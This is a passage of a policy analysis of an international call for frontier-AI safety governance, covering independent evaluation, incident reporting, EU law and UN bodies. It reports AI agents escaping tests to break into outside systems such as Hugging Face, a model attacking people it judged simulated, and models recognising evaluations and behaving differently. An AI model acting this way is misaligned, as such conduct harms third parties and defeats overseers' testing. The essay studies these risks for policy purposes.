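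Diplomats also had months to prepare the 2025 text for a summit that their leaders were attending anyway, while Støre and Stubb had a week. The four quick additions suggest that lack of time explains some of the missing signatures. It explains Italy's absence less well, because Italy, as an EU and G7 member, must have heard about the Call early and was still missing after neighbours such as France and Austria had joined. A missing name alone can't confirm either explanation, and both remain possible for Japan and India.

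### What von der Leyen's signature commits the EU to

Von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. António Costa, who chairs the European Council of national leaders and also represents the EU abroad, was not among the first signatories. So it is more accurate to say that the Commission joined than that the EU did.

Signing is a meaningful political commitment for the Commission, which proposes nearly all EU legislation and supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. If it later argued against independent evaluation, or against sharing reports of serious incidents, other governments could point out that its President had signed the call. The second request is addressed to "governments and regional organisations", and the EU is the most obvious regional organisation.

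The Commission's signature does not oblige it to propose a new law, and any proposal would still need the approval of the European Parliament and of the member states' ministers in the Council. The signature also does not let the Commission speak for the 15 member states that had not signed by 24 September. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding agreement with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. The ruling shows that the Commission cannot always commit the Union to a non-binding text on its own. It may not apply to the call, because the Swiss agreement came out of negotiations over a Swiss financial contribution, and an open appeal is a looser kind of document.

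The Commission can do least on the third request, because the leaders address it to UN member states and the EU is only an observer in the General Assembly. Its representatives may speak there but cannot vote or sponsor a resolution. Any European support for exploring an institution has to come from the EU's member states, which have one vote each and include some that did not sign the call.

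## What does it ask of AI companies?

The leaders address companies in one 22-word sentence. In the text that the President of Finland published, they ask for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing, independent evaluation, and "qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access to assess risks". The largest American developers already do some version of all this. How much the request would change therefore depends on how strictly these phrases are interpreted, and the leaders did not name anyone to interpret them.

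### Protocols, and the word "mandatory"

The request companies can meet most easily is for "transparent safety protocols". By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had all published such protocols, usually called frameworks or policies. A typical one lists the AI abilities that most worry the company, such as helping with biological weapons, the tests for each ability, and the results that trigger extra safeguards. Each company writes and applies its own rules, and can change them.

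Checking whether a company kept its rules takes evidence about particular models. Anthropic publishes some of this evidence in its risk reports. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The February report also drew heavily on tests and monitoring results that the public could not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The leaders did not ask anyone to publish such results, since the word "transparent" in the Call describes the protocols.

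"Mandatory" could mean two things. Read literally, it means that a company's own protocol forbids staff to release a model until they have tested it, a rule that management can waive. The leaders may instead want the law to require testing, in which case they should not be asking companies. The ambiguity may have helped to gather signatures, because governments that dislike regulation could accept the first meaning and those that already regulate could cite the second.

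Under either meaning, nobody is responsible for judging the results. A company could publish its protocol, run every test, bring in outsiders, learn that its model is dangerous and still release it while complying with the wording. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic went further in their summer plans. Constantin reported that all three wanted a body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, similar to the American aviation regulator. A one-page statement could hardly have set pass marks, which are technical and change quickly, but it could have specified who should set them for companies.

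### How an outside evaluation works

An evaluation begins with an agreement on what the evaluators may see and publish. With the most basic access, they use the public interface or a similar connection to an unreleased model. Other people can repeat such tests cheaply, but if the model refuses a request, the evaluators can't tell what it could have done.

Evaluators with deeper access can use a version of the model without the usual safeguards. They can also read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts, to look for intentions that don't show in the final answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR chain-of-thought access to internal models for a joint study, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's own summary.

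Another kind of access is to internal records, including training data, monitoring logs and earlier test results. Evaluators usually need to interview staff to understand these records, but can then use them to check what a company says about itself, which they can't do by questioning the model.

METR (2026), for example, tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, with basic access to the model and a little background information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and compared the results with those of earlier models. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research exercise. Evaluators look for such details because they can't tell from a score alone why a model failed, or whether it succeeded by cheating.

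Getting from scores to a statement about risk is harder. METR hoped to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, but the tasks were not hard enough. It concluded, based partly on past trends and on what Anthropic had told it, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This was useful public information but would have been a weak basis for a law under which a model passes or fails.

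The company usually checks the evaluator's draft for secrets before publication. In the joint study, the four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its conclusions. The Call does not specify what evaluators may disclose, so an evaluator could have "sufficient access to assess risks" and still be allowed to tell only the company about a serious risk it found.

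### Who counts as qualified?

No public authority licenses AI evaluators, so for now the company that grants access decides who is qualified. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and for independence, which rules out evaluators who own its shares. It works with METR, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said tests should also be repeatable.

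Evaluators also have to be secure, since attackers who can't break into an AI company may target the evaluators it shares secrets with. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

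Independence is a matter of degree. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies. But the companies give it free use of their models, and it can study their records only with their permission. This gives METR a reason to be gentle. Its blunt review in May suggests that it hasn't been, but a system that depends on one nonprofit's character is fragile.

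### What METR saw at Anthropic

On 12 September, nine days before the Call, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them the same access as employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing this with a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Anthropic had also joined a White House pledge on outside evaluation.

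By then, METR had been studying for two months how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to test each model before the next arrives.

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. METR called this "unprecedented access", but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The evaluators also saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*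 (2026).

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The best public evidence for this estimate is an index that combines many test scores into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. The restriction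 to "well-specified" tasks also matters, because a task with a gradable answer is easier to automate than deciding which experiment is worth running.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much as individual work does, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

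Readers can't check most of this. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help rival companies speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reported that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

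Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would make AI development harder to slow down. But withholding them also helps Anthropic compete with its rivals, and nobody outside the company can tell which redactions were necessary. A public authority with the right to read the full version could check this without publishing it, but the leaders did not ask for such an authority in their request to companies.

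The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was therefore narrowly accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

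The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The leaders want this kind of check, in which an independent evaluator with good access questions how a company has applied its own protocol. METR could publish its doubts, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on them.

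### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in real use. Evaluators call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

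In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose such a model would do something harmful once in every hundred ordinary tasks. In a thousand test runs where it suspected nothing, evaluators would expect to see about ten cases. If it suspects a test in 960 of the runs, it might misbehave only in the other 40, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the evaluators would report a thousand runs without a problem.

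The 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model did act on it, using tools that read a model's internal states. It found that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company had barely estimated how large this influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

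It is unclear whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test. In the July incident at AISI, suspicion accompanied worse behaviour, as Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found its justifications for this invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, since a model has more reason to look safe in a test than to look dangerous.

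Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise, for example by giving the model realistic data and tool responses. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than expected.

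An outsider with only the public interface can see a model's answers, but needs its chain of thought or internal states to judge whether it behaved differently because it was being tested. What counted as "sufficient access" for a model in 2024 may not be sufficient now, so any fixed standard would need regular revision.

### Harm before release

A duty to carry out "pre-deployment" tests would not have prevented the events that led to the Call, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. Such a duty might even lead to more tests of that kind.

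Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR recorded when each model became available to most employees, including models that Anthropic never released. Such a model can write code, handle internal systems and help to build its successor while outsiders are still studying the previous generation. The leaders' request covers this period if "deployment" includes internal use. If the word means only release to customers, the request leaves out most of the risk METR was studying. California's law is clearer, because it requires the largest developers to provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

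One remedy is to evaluate companies at regular intervals, whether or not they are about to release anything. The joint study by METR and the four companies took this approach and focused on agents that might cause harm inside the company that built them.

### What EU law already requires

Much of what the call asks of AI companies is already law in the EU. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. It applies to any company, including American ones, that puts such a model on the European market. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out how to comply.

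| The Call | The AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and keep documents that the Commission can demand. They need not publish most of them. |
| Mandatory testing | Developers must test their models, including by simulated attack. They need no approval before release. |
| Independent evaluation | The Act does not require developers to hire outsiders. The code does, with exceptions. |
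| Qualified evaluators | The Commission can appoint its own independent experts. |
| Sufficient access | The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. |

The main difference is that the Commission judges the result. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Public authorities also have trouble finding good evaluators, and METR gives technical help to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

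The summer's incidents are the first serious test of these powers. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies as of 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the decision might slip into January and described these as the first cases under the rules for general-purpose models. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

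Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that some lawyers doubt the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, so the company has a respectable argument, based on the wording, that they were exempt.

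The Commission could answer that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent inside another company's servers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escape well. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the European market at the time, because the duty to manage its risks continues after release. The timing may also cause a dispute, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

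If the lawyers are right, EU law has the same gap as the leaders' request. The EU could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model without proper tests, but the AI Act would give it little power to act if a model caused harm during the tests.

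## What does it ask of governments?

In their second request, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Governments, unlike AI companies, can turn a standard into law and officially warn another state of a danger. Officials were already working on standards and incident reports. "Ensure" is the strongest verb in the three requests, but the leaders did not suggest who would pay for the access.

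### Who writes the standards

A useful standard for frontier models would specify how to test a model and report the result. The established standards bodies have mostly worked on other things. ISO and IEC, which write international standards for industry, published their best-known AI standard in 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibility and recording risks, but does not limit what a model may be able to do. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, but they have concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and missed their first deadline, in April 2025.

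The AI security institutes work more directly on the problem. They have had an international network since 2024, and it completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them had backed the Call by 24 September, if the Commission's signature counts for the EU. The network therefore lets experts from these signatories work with American and British experts, whether or not their leaders sign the same agreements.

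Several smaller agreements overlap with the call. In June, South Korea signed a memorandum on AI standards with Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada, under which they plan joint workshops and a guide, according to Haberler's *Güney Kore, yapay zeka standardizasyonunda işbirliği için 4 ülkeyle mutabakat zaptı imzaladı* (2026). Britain and Canada agreed in October to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

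If governments take too long, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may set up their planned standards body first. It would follow the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That authority is self-regulatory, but a federal agency supervises it and has to approve its rules. Without a similar agency for AI, the companies' body would operate without that supervision.

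### One model, two verdicts

Suppose Canada and Singapore both test a model's ability to break into computers, using the same tasks, and both treat a score of 50 percent or more as dangerous. The model has a 20 percent chance of completing each task on any one attempt. The Canadian testers allow one attempt per task, record a score of about 20 percent and clear the model. The Singaporean testers allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them works. All ten attempts fail about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), so Singapore records a score of about 89 percent and calls the model dangerous.

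Singapore's test is closer to an attack by someone who can keep trying unnoticed, and Canada's is closer to an attack by someone who is locked out after the first failure, so neither country has made a mistake. Testers can also differ over the model's tools, its time limit, the language of the prompts and whether its safeguards are on. The institutes' network ran its first joint test in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that even small differences in method could affect the results.

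A common standard could require testers to use certain settings, or at least to publish the ones they used. If a company then quoted the more lenient result, others could see why it was more lenient. Whether 50 percent is the right limit would remain a political decision about how much risk to accept. Coordination could do harm if every country ran the same test, because they would all miss the same problems and developers could train their models to pass it. I would prefer common rules for reporting results to a single compulsory test.

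### What a reporting system needs

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of a test. A reporting system that did not rely on their goodwill would need to define what must be reported, who must report it and by when, and name a recipient able to act. It would also have to protect confidential details, because companies write as little as they can when they expect a report to leak. The EU and California have most of these elements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has worked on a common reporting format.

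| | EU | California | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Mainly death or injury after a loss of control or theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Harm (an "incident") or an event that could plausibly lead to it (a "hazard") |
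| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Nobody, but anyone may |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A public database |
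| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Reports are exempt from the public records law | Leaves privacy, security and intellectual property laws in place |

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information for an incident report, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates. The framework is designed to complement national rules. It would help authorities compare reports, but it can't require companies to file them. The OECD's database has drawn its cases from the news media.

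The biggest difficulty is defining which incidents developers must report. Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published three days before the Call. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. The brief recommends that governments extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and specify which data developers must keep.

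Earlier work covered only part of this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI, like aviation and nuclear power, as a danger to national security, but its mandatory regime would apply only after deployment, so it would not have covered the break-ins of 2026.

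A broad definition would also create problems, because the recipient would get more reports than it could read if every odd action by an agent in a test counted as a near miss. A workable rule might require quick reports when an agent reaches an outside system and periodic summaries of everything else. The leaders limited their request to "serious" incidents but left governments to decide which incidents count as serious.

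The United States, which did not sign the call, has begun building its own channel for incident reports. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Reports would go to federal officials, who would have no evident duty to share them with other countries.

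### A break-in across a border

Suppose an AI agent under test in San Francisco gets onto the internet and copies patient records from a hospital in Nairobi, and nobody is hurt. The company probably doesn't have to report this to California, unless the model also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. If the model is not yet on the European market, the company may not have to report it to the EU either. Kenyan law requires the hospital to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, but the hospital may never learn of it. The company has the records that explain the break-in, but no AI reporting rule requires it to send them to Kenya.

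In a shared system, the company would tell an American authority, which would alert a named contact in Nairobi, perhaps within a day. Kenya would need to know which system the agent had entered, how it got in, what it took and whether it still had access, but would not need the model or the design of the test. National computer emergency teams already exchange similar warnings about ordinary hacking, and the Paris signatories want to build on such arrangements. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion through a public mailbox, which shows how much a named contact would help.

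In the Nairobi case the victim is abroad, so somebody clearly has to contact Kenya. The decision is harder when an agent finds a new way out of widely used test software but enters no outside system. Nobody has been harmed, but every laboratory using that software is exposed. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a national incident warrants international coordination, and proposed eight.

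On 28 October, at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed starting with a pilot. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what information to exchange, then test how to exchange it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported Wong as saying that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although users also see failures and near misses that trigger no reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported that the pilot would be voluntary and that Finland and Norway promised expert talks without setting a timetable.

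Reports from users would be useful, but a hospital cannot report an intruder it has not noticed. A reporting duty on the large developers would also miss some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may have no records of what the model did.

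### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Wong took aviation as his example. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and any proceedings over blame are separate. This makes it easier for people to be candid with investigators. The United States goes further with near misses. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. GovAI suggests trying something similar for AI developers, with legal protection for those that report early and candidly.

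The comparison with aviation fails in a few important ways. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, and investigators can take its flight recorder, whereas the records of an AI break-in usually belong to the company under investigation. Leniency for pilots who admit mistakes protects people who don't own the airline, but the same leniency for an AI company reporting on itself could protect managers who had ignored warnings from their staff. The case for protecting employees is stronger, and the governments in Paris promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Aviation investigations can also take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model twice.

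### Access for every region

People in Kenya and South Africa, the two African signatories at the launch, use the same models as everyone else, often in languages that testers elsewhere neglect. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu, the most common first language in South Africa, and GPT-4 complied with about half of them, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in English. Today's models are very different, but an evaluator in Durban would still be more likely than one in London to think of testing in Zulu.

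Kenya, unlike South Africa, belongs to the institutes' network. Membership lets Kenya take part in discussions about methods, but doesn't give it the right to test a model before release. Companies grant access for such tests by agreement, and they have more reason to grant it to the American or British government than to Kenya's.

Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, and Britain began with £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. A much smaller team of 20 might cost around $6 million a year, assuming $3 million for staff and $3 million for computing and security. Twenty such teams would cost $120 million a year, which is little compared with what AI companies spend but a lot for health or science ministries to give up. The teams would also compete with the companies for the same few specialists. Regional centres would cost less, but neighbouring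 governments would have to agree on where to put them.

There is little sign of money for this purpose. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other funders announced £80 million for AI in Africa, but it was for development work rather than testing frontier models. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries basic AI skills, data and computing power. The Paris signatories recognised that the institutes' network could make methods and results more accessible across regions, and agreed to create a public repository that could include testing tools and results. They specified no funding for either. Kenya and South Africa did not sign.

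A public repository costs little and would help a new institute, but the most important findings are the least suited to it. If evaluators discover that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the prompts and answers that prove it are dangerous, and each additional institute that holds them is another target for thieves. Governments could publish general methods, tell every country what the evaluators concluded and how serious the danger is, and restrict the prompts and answers to a few secure laboratories.

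Kenya would then have to take the verdict on trust, possibly from a country whose companies built the model. Many smaller countries similarly rely on the World Health Organization's assessments of medicines instead of repeating the work. They can do so partly because the WHO's assessors see the manufacturer's full file and can inspect its factories, and because the organisation answers to the countries that rely on it.

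## What international institution does it propose?

In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders' third request is that UN member states "build on existing international mechanisms" and "explore creating" an institution. The second part is weaker because it asks governments only to consider an institution. A government that dislikes the idea of a new agency could do both without supporting one.

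The leaders did not say the institution should be part of the UN. Countries could set it up inside the UN, by a separate treaty, or in a small group that others join later.

The leaders list three functions for the institution. The first is to "set standards", but they do not say whether these would apply to companies or governments, or whether they would be binding. The second is to "enable verification", which requires rules to check against, and no binding international rules on frontier models exist yet. The third is to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". In the Call, a model crosses a threshold by reaching a certain level of ability, whereas in the NTB fact box that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen published, a state crosses it. The institution would then bring states together to discuss the model. The leaders do not say which states would attend, who would decide that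 a model had crossed a threshold, or what the meeting could do about it.

### The missing powers

The leaders did not ask for an institution that could inspect a company, license a model, punish anyone or order a developer to stop. They didn't rule these powers out, and states that explore the idea could add them. But each power would need a treaty, and fewer leaders would probably have signed if the call had mentioned any of them.

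Suppose a company in California trains a model whose hacking ability passes the agreed threshold. If the company or the American government reports this, the institution can call a meeting, perhaps within days. Delegates can compare test results, warn the people who run hospitals and power grids, and ask the company to delay release. But the company can still release the model without breaking any international rule. American authorities might be able to stop the release under American law, and other governments might keep the model out of their own markets. The institution has no inspectors, so if nobody reports the model, there may be no meeting.

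Such a meeting could still be useful. Any UN member can already ask the Security Council to discuss a danger to international peace, but a government that does this over another country's AI company starts a dispute with that country. A trigger that states agree on in advance makes the meeting less of an accusation.

### What states could build on

The UN has two AI bodies of its own, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs as needed, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore tell governments how dangerous something is but not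 what to do about it. The Assembly gave it no right to demand data from companies.

The Assembly created the Panel by consensus but appointed its members by a vote in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations record. The United States had asked for the vote and objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

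The Panel presented a preliminary report in July. Its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out on 21 September, the same day as the Call. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals. It did not predict a severe loss of control. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which supports having some international arrangement but does not favour a particular one. A second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, followed in November. UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its finding that people can get round safety protections more easily in some low-resource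 languages.

The other UN body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days, open to every member state and to companies, academics and campaigners. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting's main product is a summary by its two chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the points on which they saw views converging, none of which concerns capability thresholds or verification: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and of children, and the need for cooperation.

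The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. This limit is a problem for an institution concerned with frontier models, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers may also be able to break into an army's.

Changing either body will take time. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its chairs must consult governments on priorities for AI governance, and the results will inform a wider review of digital cooperation in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, says this is members' only chance to review them and perhaps give them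 "more teeth". Governments need not wait for the review, because any of them may propose a resolution at any time.

Outside the UN, the AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have no fixed membership, and the host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credited the early meetings with safety commitments by companies, an international scientific report on AI safety, and the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to the Call. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised in a statement there that governments have a role in identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations noted. Støre and Stubb took up the idea of governments agreeing on thresholds more than two years later.

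At a summit in February 2026, 89 countries and the EU endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported, but its principles are voluntary and range from skills to energy efficiency. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up to the paper by Velasco and colleagues, concluded that informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat limit the series' long-term influence on policy.

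The ten-member network of AI security institutes does the most technical work. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes how members jointly tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Their first guidance document explains, among other things, how to get a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI reported that they planned to write about agents next.

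The network has no authority over companies. Among its members, the EU can legally demand access to a model, but the British institute can't. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British institute's early access to frontier models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat. NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, says the institute intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but it means the network is not neutral.

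These mechanisms already cover part of what the leaders want. The institutes write guidance on testing, which could become standards. The Dialogue and the summits convene states, but on dates fixed long in advance, not when a model crosses a threshold. The Panel could advise on whether a model has crossed one. None of them has a mandate for verification, so states that want it will need to create a new body or give an existing one a very different job.

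### Designs from other fields

People who propose an AI institution usually borrow from four older ones: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

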